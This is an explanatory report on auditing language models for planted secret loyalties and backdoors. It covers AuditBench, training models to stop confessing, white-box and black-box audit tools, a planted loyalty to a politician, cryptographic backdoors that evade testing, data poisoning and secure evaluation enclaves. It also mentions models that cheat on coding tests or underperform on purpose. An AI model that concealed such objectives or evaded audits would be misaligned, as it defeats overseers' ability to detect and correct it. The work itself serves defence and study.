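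Anthropic used these tools in its own audit of Claude Opus 4. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether the company's pre-release audit would notice a model trained to sabotage Anthropic (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and concealment is what makes a secret allegiance hard to detect.

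### AuditBench

All the work on the 2025 game concerned one model with one objective. Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, AuditBench, with 56 models. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, had it play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering every user, while others appear only in certain conversations. Four of the models have a "secret loyalty", a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy.

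The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Half the models learned it from 3,000 sample conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4.

Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They used software to elicit confessions and a language model to rewrite the answers that gave something away. They trained half the models on the rewritten answers alone and the rest with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confession. In a post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before this stage, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51 per cent of the test prompts and models trained on conversations to about 9 per cent. After KTO, the rates were about 2 and 1 per cent.

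The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It always had ordinary chat, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to list ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a government that made ten accusations against a developer and got nine wrong would soon lose credibility.

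| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success over all models |
|---|---|---|
| None | black-box | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | black-box | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user-turn sampling or text completion, one call at a time | grey-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling in batches | grey-box | 51.6% |
| User-turn sampling in batches | grey-box | 53.2% |
| Text completion in batches | grey-box | 58.0% |
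| Steering the model towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |
| Average of all five white-box tools | white-box | about 35% |

The last figure is calculated from the averages that Sheshadri and colleagues give for each kind of model. Honesty steering made results worse almost everywhere. The other four white-box tools average 38 or 39 per cent, slightly better than chat alone.

The three best tools require the same access as the versions that made no difference. In the batch versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results. Without these versions, the agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. So access to the raw text improved results by around 20 percentage points, but only for an auditor that used it heavily.

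That gain also came mostly from models trained on documents. Text completion in batches succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on document-trained models with the simpler training against confession, and 82.6 per cent on those with KTO. Given the overall rate of 58.0 per cent, it must have succeeded only about 31 per cent of the time on models trained on conversations. The difference makes sense, because a model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 will tend to produce more of the same when asked to continue a document.

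The hardest models to audit were trained on conversations and then with KTO. On these models, the agent succeeded in 22.2 per cent of attempts averaged over all the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An insider who controls a developer's training could choose this combination. Someone who can only plant text on the web for a developer to collect is closer to the document method, which might produce a model that is easier to audit.

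User-turn sampling helped the agent detect hidden favouritism in models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this from chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. When it sampled user turns in batches, the model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then made the same requests while naming different employers and saw the difference. With the simpler training against confession, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. The second result is surprising because training on conversations had adjusted only the model's predictions of the assistant's messages, not the users'.

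If a loyal model does the same, user-turn sampling could reveal the circumstances in which it acts for its principal, which an auditor otherwise has to guess. An attacker who knows about the technique could presumably train the model against it as well. The AuditBench models had been trained to resist only questions and prefilled answers.

### Why the white-box tools did poorly

Besides sparse autoencoders, the agent could use four other tools that depend on activations. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain words. The other two tools used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations to shift its behavior in a chosen way. To get the numbers for honesty, for example, the researchers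 recorded activations on an honest answer and a dishonest one and took the difference.

Activation oracles and one of the steering tools beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Some models had learned from documents to argue against AI regulation and had the simpler training against confessing it. On these models, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and found the bias. But the agent did at least as well with batches of prefilled answers or text completions, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs with each.

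Sometimes a tool gave the agent relevant information that it couldn't use. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The autoencoder listed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Honesty steering made the audits worse because it led models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

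The white-box tools lost their advantage on models trained with KTO, where the agent did 3 to 4 points worse with the tools than with chat alone. This is discouraging because a determined attacker would use the stronger training method.

This was a narrow test of white-box access in general, though. Three of the five tools always returned results for the same 50 generic prompts, and the agent couldn't use them on a conversation of its own. If a behaviour appears only in conversations about Russian foreign policy, activations from 50 general questions may contain very little of it. The agent also had neither the training data nor permission to train the models, which had been the most productive access in UK AISI's exercise. A human expert, or a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5, might also get much more from the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between what a tool finds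 and how well an agent uses it may narrow.

Other features of the benchmark probably make auditing look easier than it is. A small amount of extra training on one narrow behaviour leaves fairly legible traces inside a model, but an allegiance mixed into months of training might not. The researchers also tuned their tools on some of the benchmark's models, including two of the four with the Russian loyalty. Plain prompting often revealed no sign of that loyalty. In separate tests of a narrower loyalty, Lamerton and Roger found that simple black-box techniques detected nothing unless the auditor knew whom the model was loyal to.

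After the first release, the researchers scanned 11,060 transcripts for unplanned behaviour and found that some models continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's reply. They traced this to an error in the KTO training data, where on average 11.2 per cent of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The agent's success rates given here come from the corrected models, but the confession rates come from the March 2026 post, which seems to predate the correction.

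### Newer ways to read a model

Several methods from later in 2026 need white-box access or something close to it, and some do better than the tools in AuditBench.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to look for unusual computation without specifying the kind of behaviour in advance. The method compares the suspect model's activations on ordinary text with those of a clean reference model. This suits an institute with no leads, but the institute would need to obtain a clean reference model, an obstacle that TrojAI's detectors also face.

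*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes planted objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand, a mild version of loyalty to a company. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on what they couldn't explain about the suspect model from a set of reference models, found features tied to each objective, and eliminated the behaviour by suppressing those features. However, they trained a separate autoencoder for each objective, using prompts on which they knew the behaviour appeared. An auditor would have to find those prompts first.

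Natural language autoencoders produce a written explanation of an activation, so the auditor doesn't have to read lists of features. Their training rewards explanations from which the activation can be reconstructed, but such an explanation can still contain false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which the true account of an activation scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than fluent versions of itself with one, two or four claims changed to false ones in only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. An auditor could easily accuse the wrong country if an explanation misnames the one a model favours. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims and improved results on auditing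 tasks, but found that longer training could make some of those results worse.

Shenoy and colleagues trained several hundred copies of Llama 3.3, each with a known behaviour, and then trained one small set of additional weights, an "introspection adapter", that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. The adapter also works on copies it was not trained on. With it, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent with the next-best tool and 44 per cent with the best earlier white-box tool. Those comparisons seem to predate the correction to AuditBench's models. On the corrected models, text completion in batches, the best grey-box tool, reached 58.0 per cent, so the adapter may have little or no lead over it.

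The adapter did less well on the copy of the 2025 model. Over 100 questions it brought out 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter, but none of the model's answers stated that it was optimising for a reward model's scores. The adapter also gave a weak signal on the two underperforming models from UK AISI's exercise. Some kind of deliberate underperformance was mentioned in 33.0 per cent of answers from those models, compared with 15.8 per cent for comparable models that were not underperforming. The adapter's main weakness is false reports. On a model with none of the behaviours it was trained to report, it tends to report one anyway.

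Such adapters fail on unfamiliar models partly because they memorise the models they are trained on. In November 2026, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé of Google DeepMind addressed this problem in *WaXup*. They averaged the weights of pairs of models to make new models with the behaviours of both, and trained the adapter on those as well. On AuditBench, this raised the rate at which models correctly described their own behaviour by 4.7 percentage points.

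A government testing a commercial model would have a harder task than Shenoy and colleagues, who normally train the adapter on a clean model and then apply it to altered copies. An outside tester would have only the finished model, with any allegiance already in it, and would have to build the adapter from that. When Shenoy and colleagues tried this with two AuditBench behaviours, the share of answers that revealed the behaviour fell from 22 to 8 per cent for one and from 26 to 10 per cent for the other. Without an adapter, it was zero. The tester would also need to make hundreds of altered copies and train one adapter across all of them. This is far more than an ordinary fine-tuning service offers, though the developer could run the work on its own machines.

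## Searches for a planted loyalty to a politician

AuditBench's secretly loyal models favour Russia in discussions of policy, so an auditor who asks about foreign affairs has a fair chance of noticing. Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty that is harder to find by accident in an experiment published in May 2026. Their model encourages a user to act on extreme views only when this would help one particular politician.

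The researchers used three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. To check that the models had learned the loyalty, they tested them on new conversations, written by a different AI model from those that wrote the training examples. When a conversation met the condition, the loyalty appeared about 70 per cent of the time at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations that lacked the condition, and at most 1 per cent of those in which the user backed a different politician. In ordinary chats, the trained models' next-token predictions were almost the same as the originals', so comparing the two on everyday requests would have given a tester very little evidence of the loyalty.

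A less selective version of the 7-billion-parameter model showed the behaviour more often with extremists who did not support the principal. It did so in 19 per cent of conversations with extremists who supported other politicians, mostly politicians who resembled the principal, and in 39 per cent of conversations with extremists who opposed the principal. The true value of the 19 per cent figure may be nearer 13 per cent, because the automated judge tended to over-count. An auditor might catch a model like this by testing how it treats extremists in general, without knowing who the principal is.

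### What the audits found

Lamerton and Roger tried five fixed techniques on each model. They asked it directly about its loyalties, prefilled its answer, prefilled a pretend private scratchpad, had it continue plain text, and let it write the user's turns as well as its own. They ran each technique's ten prompts three times, so each model gave 150 answers at each level of auditor knowledge. The table shows how many answers revealed the loyalty.

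| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The objective may be a secret loyalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The activation condition as well | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The principal, but not the condition | 7 (4.7%) | 5 (3.3%) | 9 (6.0%) |
| Both | 7 (4.7%) | 20 (13.3%) | 25 (16.7%) |

The original models, before any tampering, scored zero at every level.

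These rates are per answer, so they may understate how well an informed audit would do. An auditor who knew the politician's name and read all 150 answers from the 7-billion-parameter model would have seen five that revealed the loyalty. Those five would be hard to pick out, though, because models under this kind of questioning often invent secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger counted an answer only if it matched the politician, the condition and the behaviour. They gave their automated judge all three, and about a third of the answers it flagged were still false alarms. A real auditor who knew only the politician's name couldn't check answers against the condition or the behaviour.

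Knowing the activation condition made no difference, but the zeros in the third row are only weak evidence that this knowledge is useless. They are good evidence against the fixed prompts, which, judging by the examples in the paper, mostly tried to get the model to talk about its loyalty. An auditor who knows the condition could instead pose as an angry extremist, send the same message with different politicians' names, and compare the answers.

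The researchers also had Petri, the automated tester from AuditBench, play the user in longer conversations. They ran it 20 times for each model at each level, and people read the transcripts. Petri never triggered the loyalty at the first three levels. When it was given both the politician and the condition, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the three main models. But the behaviour also appeared in 70 per cent of conversations with the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which nobody had tampered with. A weak model will often comply with an extreme request, whoever it benefits.

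To separate loyalty from mere compliance, Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names. The real principal stood out on three of the four scores that Petri gives for harmful behaviour. With the fixed techniques, the behaviour appeared in 18 per cent of answers for the principal and 4 to 8 per cent for the others. When Petri was given the name but not the condition, the comparison showed no meaningful difference, so correctly suspecting the principal was not enough to confirm the loyalty with Petri.

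### The arithmetic of blind querying

A tester with no lead can try to make up for it with volume. If a behaviour appears in response to a share *p* of the tester's prompts, one prompt misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

When *p* is small, this is close to 1 − *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>, which reaches 95 per cent when *pn* is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/*p* prompts.

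| Share of prompts that set off the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 100,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | about 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | about 30 million |

Even at a rate of one in a million prompts, a service that handled a billion prompts a day would produce the behaviour a thousand times a day. An attacker would choose the condition that triggers it so that those thousand conversations were the ones useful to them.

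The rule also shows that a clean result proves little. Besides the four models already described, Lamerton and Roger trained three more on diluted data. Across all seven, the fixed techniques found nothing in 3,150 answers at the first three levels. Even if those answers were independent draws from one pool, the true rate could still be nearly one in 1,000.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. A thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than a thousand different questions. It also assumes that *p* is the rate for the tester's own prompts. That rate may differ greatly from the rate among the public, and may be zero if the tester never writes as an angry extremist. A good lead on what triggers the behaviour helps far more than a large number of prompts. For Lamerton and Roger's models, *p* was about 0.7 in conversations written to meet the condition, so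 three such conversations would have a 97 per cent chance of showing the behaviour at least once.

The test also works only if the model behaves as it would in use. The activation condition included evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's probe, so a clumsy imitation of an extremist might not trigger the loyalty.

Finally, the tester has to recognise the behaviour. If they recognise it only one time in ten, they need ten times as many prompts, or 30 million in the one-in-a-million case. If their software wrongly flags one innocent answer in 1,000, a run of 3 million prompts will produce about 3,000 false alarms and three real cases, and somebody has to investigate them all. A person can settle each case by reading it if the model incites violence, but not if it shows subtle favouritism.

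### Backdoors that no amount of querying will find

An attacker can also make *p* so small that no feasible number of prompts would be enough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, using methods from cryptography. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the sample will almost certainly miss inputs that the firm designed to be rare. With a secret key, the firm can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount.

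Their first construction uses a digital signature, which computers also use to check that a software update came from its manufacturer. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The tampered classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it answers exactly as the original model would. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

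The weights don't help a tester find such an input either. A tester could still use them to discover that the model contains a signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide in this construction. A government with the weights might therefore learn that someone had tampered with the model without ever finding an input that triggers the backdoor.

The second construction hides the tampering from someone who has the weights as well, but the proof covers only two simple types of network. One type classifies an input *x* according to whether this sum is positive or negative:

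Σ *wᵢ* · cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*))

Here ⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The algorithm draws each *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random and trains only the weights *wᵢ*. The attacker draws the *gᵢ* from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. A small secret change to *x* then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each term, and therefore of the sum, which changes the classifier's answer.

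Telling the attacker's numbers from honestly generated ones is as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers use to design codes that should resist quantum computers. Even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers, an examiner would have no feasible way to detect the backdoor. Under a different assumption, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero.

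Frontier models differ greatly from these networks because developers train all their layers, over a huge number of gradient steps. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their hidden backdoors would survive that training, and they call this part of their work a proof of concept. The backdoor also has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees both a triggered input and the original can subtract one from the other to recover the key and reuse it.

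Neither construction would have suited the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted. A signature works as a trigger only if the person typing it has the key, and the extremists whom the model encourages don't know they are part of a plan. An attacker who wants strangers to set off a loyalty needs a trigger that arises in ordinary conversation, and a tester can in principle write that conversation too. The proofs are a bigger worry for a loyalty that the principal's own agents activate with a password.

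*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors planted by an attacker who can only poison the training data, where the rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The training process has to learn the rule from those examples to install the backdoor. A defender with full access to the model and the same number of labelled examples could run the same process and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

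This doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, which are about an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. An insider at a developer might have that control, but someone who posts poisoned text on the web would not. Kaneko's result is also of little use to a tester starting a search, because it requires examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. It would be more useful after an incident, when investigators might have such examples.

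### Reading the training data

If someone plants a loyalty through training examples, a tester who can read the training data can look for those examples instead of guessing what triggers the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger mixed their loyal examples into ordinary conversations in three different proportions. For each mix, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 randomly chosen conversations from 1 to 5 on how concerning each was as training data.

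| Share of the mix that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5, out of 100 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The rater was given no hint of what to look for, and a person who checked only its top-rated conversations would have found a planted example in every mix. The models trained on these mixes were even harder to catch by questioning. They still showed the loyalty in 56 to 65 per cent of the conversations that met the condition, but when Petri was given both the politician and the condition, it set off the behaviour in 3 of 20 conversations with one model and in none with the other two.

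In an earlier account of the experiment, Lamerton and Roger argue that one such example should be enough to start a full investigation, since nobody has an innocent reason to train a model on guidance for political violence. Their argument is reasonable for this loyalty, but a loyalty that made a model slightly favor one company would leave examples that are much easier to explain away.

Poisoned conversations were also very common in these mixes. In each sample, the rater gave its top score to two innocent conversations, a false alarm rate of about 2 per cent. At that rate, a million innocent conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms. If the data contained only a few hundred planted conversations and the rater caught half of them, reviewers would still have to read many false alarms to find each one. The innocent conversations came from a public collection of chats with AI models,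 some of them explicit, so a developer's carefully selected data might produce fewer false alarms.

An attacker might well need only a few hundred examples for a simple backdoor. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* cites a finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 malicious documents were enough for models of up to 13 billion weights, however much clean data was in the training set. The essay argues that a loyalty probably takes more examples, because the model has to learn a goal and not just a response to a phrase, and that data filtering is therefore more promising against loyalties than against simple backdoors. Lamerton and Roger's results support the claim that a loyalty takes more examples. Their backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations.

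A commenter on the essay strongly disagreed, arguing that a large model already knows who the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a secret supporter would behave, so training only has to connect that knowledge to a cue. The author agreed that the knowledge is already there but still expected that making a model pursue a goal reliably would take more data. How much more is unknown, which matters because if the commenter is right, the planted examples could be few enough to get lost among the false alarms.

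The training examples may not look suspicious. The essay describes Phantom Transfer, an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which one model passed a fondness for the United Kingdom to another through training text that didn't openly mention the country. Neither a fully informed AI judge nor paraphrasing every example stopped the transfer. General fondness for a country is much simpler than a loyalty that appears only with the right user, so the experiment doesn't prove that an attacker could hide Lamerton and Roger's planted loyalty in the same way. Still, finding nothing suspicious in the training data can't rule out a planted loyalty.

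### How addressable the threat is

The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the threat serious partly because of this experiment. It cites working examples of loyalties that evade black-box audits as evidence that people can already train such loyalties into open-weight models. Lamerton contributed to both papers, so they are not independent.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* argues that the threat is addressable, but doesn't claim to have a working method yet. A secretly loyal model serves a specific principal, so defenders know what to look for, whereas a model that goes wrong by accident could end up with almost any goal. The paper proposes five directions for research, which include measuring how well existing defences work on secret loyalties and finding out whether anyone can detect or remove one after training.

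The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, who are either senior officials in adversary, American and allied governments or leaders of AI companies. Including all the technical staff who could access the training systems brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. Either list is short enough for testers to work through.

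However, a tester also needs the activation condition, and nobody has a short list of possible conditions. Lamerton and Roger say that an auditor could in principle test every combination of principal and condition, but they expect this to cost too much for even a moderately broad search. They used 20 Petri conversations for each principal they compared. At 20 conversations per combination, testing 25 principals and 100 conditions would take 50,000 conversations, which a government could probably manage. Testing 2,000 principals and 10,000 conditions would take 400 million. Even with the right combination, 20 conversations can be too few, as happened with two of the models trained on diluted data.

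The essay gives other reasons for optimism that don't depend on searching one model. An attacker is unlikely to get into every company at once, so a government could have models from several companies check one another's work. If investigators find a planted loyalty and trace it to the person responsible, they can stop that person from trying again. Defenders might also copy the attacker's method, plant loyalties of their own and study the traces these leave. The essay calls this last idea a weak claim. It also expresses doubts about cross-checking, saying that one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the rest and leave no comparable model to check against. It also expresses uncertainty about whether the leading developers have the monitoring and security these defences need.

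One reader of the essay questioned whether "loyalty" means anything definite for software that lacks a person's continuity over time. Lamerton and Roger's definition of a narrow loyalty avoids this problem because it refers only to changes in output that a tester can measure. The question is harder to answer for a broad loyalty.

The detection rates in this experiment are not reliable estimates for such a loyalty in a frontier model. The largest model had 32 billion weights and a single prescribed behaviour, which appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources and better data could close that gap. They also suggest that the loyalty might be easier to detect in more capable models, because it would carry over to more of the situations an auditor invents. Their results on this are mixed. The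 fixed techniques did better on the larger models when both the principal and the condition were known, but there was no clear trend when only the principal was known.

A broad loyalty could also be easier or harder to detect. A model that looked for ways to serve its principal in every conversation would give testers many more chances to see it act, which raises *p*. But it could hold back whenever it suspected a test and choose small favours that look like ordinary judgement, so testers would recognise a smaller share of the favours they saw.

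Lamerton and Roger didn't try any methods that use a model's activations. They cite 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which simple probes detected models with planted backdoors, but add that the probes might not work on a model trained to deceive more thoroughly. They conclude in the conference version of their abstract that black-box audits will probably need to be combined with data monitoring and white-box auditing. Their experiment supports the need for data monitoring, but white-box methods remain untested on these models.

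## Ways to grant deeper access without handing over the weights

Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits found the planted loyalty only when the auditor already knew which politician it served. A government without such a lead would want to look inside the model or read its training data. Developers have reasons to refuse both, mostly concerning what outsiders might take away, so researchers have designed ways to let them study a model without being able to copy it.

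### Why developers hold back

The most obvious fear is theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the finished product without paying for the training. On a scale of low, medium and high, Hurel and colleagues rate the theft risk of letting someone read a model's internals as high. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues recommend letting testers use weights only in environments that block exports, with logged sessions and accounts that expire automatically.

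Hurel and colleagues also point out that letting someone only prompt a model still carries some risk of theft, since a competitor can train its own model on the answers. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this. The ratings are rough, and the researchers call them indicative. Many of the real incidents they cite didn't involve evaluators.

Developers also worry about trade secrets, which can leak through surprisingly modest access. Charnock and colleagues cite work that recovered details of a model's size and design from its token probabilities. The last step of a language model multiplies a list of numbers *h* by a fixed table of weights *W* to get a score for every token:

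*s* = *Wh*

Suppose *h* has 8,000 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Every list of 100,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same 8,000 columns of *W*. A tester who collects 10,000 lists will find that only 8,000 are independent and that the rest can be calculated from them. The tester has then learned the model's width, which the developer may never have published.

The training data reveal more, and Charnock and colleagues warn that full disclosure would show competitors how a developer selects and filters its data. They suggest nondisclosure agreements, temporary accounts and limiting each evaluator to what the work requires. These precautions are ordinary in other industries, but they protect documents better than know-how. An evaluator who tests models for several companies may unintentionally pass on one company's methods to another.

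Outside testing also takes staff time, including time to set up the safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues accept that a company may have few people with the right experience. They propose common standards to shorten negotiations and a company liaison to coordinate each evaluation. Neither would prevent a long test from delaying a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during the test.

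Finally, the evaluator may leak sensitive information. A tester who has fine-tuned a model or studied its filters knows how to get past its defences, and a hacker could steal that knowledge. Hurel and colleagues propose that developers check an evaluator's security before granting access, and that contracts require the evaluator to report any breach. UK AISI's July 2026 incident gives developers a recent reason to insist on such checks.

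Charnock and colleagues conclude that safeguards can probably deal with these problems. They add that companies often invite outside assessments that no law requires, so the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks. That argument is weaker for deep access, because the invited assessments were mostly black-box and so mainly show that companies consider shallow access worthwhile.

### Whether access could help to shape a loyalty

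The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* objects that the access officials need to check a model for hidden loyalties would also let them shape its behaviour. The foundation, an American think tank, worries mainly about loyalty to the executive branch. Agencies such as CAISI and the National Security Agency have good reason to check whether a model favours its developer or a foreign state, but not whether it favours their own superiors.

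Most of the access in question would not let an agency change the model that customers use. Reading activations does not alter a model, and fine-tuning through an interface changes only a separate copy. The foundation's argument is mostly about pressure on developers. The executive branch buys AI products, decides which chips companies may export and enforces antitrust law. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. If the same government also judges whether a model is biased, a developer can work out which answers would please it without any official asking for them.

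Deeper access could add to that pressure. An agency that could read a model's activations, instead of only prompting it, could complain about how the model represents the president as well as about its answers. The agency's staff would also learn which detection methods fail, which would help anyone who wants to plant a hidden loyalty in a model.

The foundation still supports deep access for the right evaluator. It reports that in the 2025 auditing game, only the team limited to querying the model failed to find the hidden objective. It wants Congress to give the job to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a new body with similar independence and a legal right to test. It suggests that independent researchers meanwhile start auditing the commercial models that congressional offices already use.

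The foundation also thinks developers would gain from this, because they could tell an official who wanted a hidden loyalty in a model that auditors would catch it. That would be true only if auditors reliably caught hidden loyalties, and so far they haven't, even in experiments with much smaller models. The foundation also writes that every institution positioned to evaluate frontier models is inside the US executive branch, but this overlooks UK AISI. Still, the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold models from UK AISI, which suggests that the executive branch can influence a foreign evaluator's access too.

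### Running the evaluator's code on the developer's servers

Five arrangements could give a tester more than prompts while the developer keeps control of the weights. They differ in how deep they go and in whether they could include the training data:

| Arrangement | Deepest access to the model | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Interface that runs the evaluator's code | activations and gradients (AL3) | only with a separate search tool |
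| Fine-tuning through an interface | training on the evaluator's data (AL2), or with the evaluator's own measure of error (AL3) | no |
| Secure enclave, a sealed computing environment | whatever both sides agree to run | possible in principle |
| On-site work | anything the developer's own staff can do | possible |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | anything the developer's own staff can do | possible, along with records and interviews |

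In the first arrangement, the evaluator sends a program along with the prompts. The developer's server runs the model, pauses at a chosen layer, passes the activations to the program and returns the program's result. The program might apply a probe for deception and return one score per conversation. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a standard interface of this kind, with controls on how much information can leave the server.

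Those controls matter because activations can reveal the weights. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to produce another list, *y* = *Wx*. A tester who sees enough pairs of *x* and *y* can solve for *W*. If the table has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, 8,000 independent pairs are enough. But the tester would have to export about 128 million numbers to recover 64 million weights, so an export cap that prevents copying the weights directly also prevents this attack. A probe's scores take up almost no space, so the developer could let the evaluator's program read everything and still strictly limit what leaves the server.

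A strict cap would hinder a search more than a routine test. A tester without a specific problem in mind has to browse the model's features and follow up on any that seem out of place, which is hard through a channel that returns only scores. The tester could instead browse in a monitored session on the developer's system and export only the findings.

A more serious problem is that the developer can read the tester's prompts and programs. If a government sends 500 pairs of questions that differ only in whether they name the company's chief executive, the staff running the server will know whom the government suspects. Someone who had planted a loyalty to the executive could then retrain the model to pass the test, or connect the interface to a copy without that loyalty.

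Fine-tuning through an interface has the same weakness, since the tester's training examples also show what the tester is looking for. This kind of fine-tuning is already in commercial use, and Charnock and colleagues note that customers could fine-tune GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud. But Hurel and colleagues rate changing a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, because it could let someone remove safeguards or add a backdoor. They recommend doing it in a sandbox. The risk to the public is small if the altered copy stays there until the developer deletes it.

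In a search for hidden loyalties, fine-tuning would be most useful for testing the search methods. A government could plant loyalties in copies of the model and see how many its methods find. If they missed most of the planted ones, finding nothing in the original would be weak evidence that it has none.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave hides a computation from the owner of the computer it runs on. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two parties who don't trust each other can use one. The chip manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognise the chip's signature. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in memory with it, so the cloud company can't read the contents. The chip also computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each layer of software as it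 loads, and signs the result.

Both sides compare those fingerprints with the ones they expect, a check called attestation. If the fingerprints match, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the prompts, both encrypted. The enclave runs only the code that both have approved, releases the agreed results and shuts down. The developer never sees the prompts, so they would not reveal a suspect to it.

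UK AISI took part in an early trial in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenMined, which makes the software for approving the code. The partners used stand-ins for anything secret, according to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers ran for 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial gave UK AISI no access to a frontier model, and OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial didn't protect either side's real secrets.

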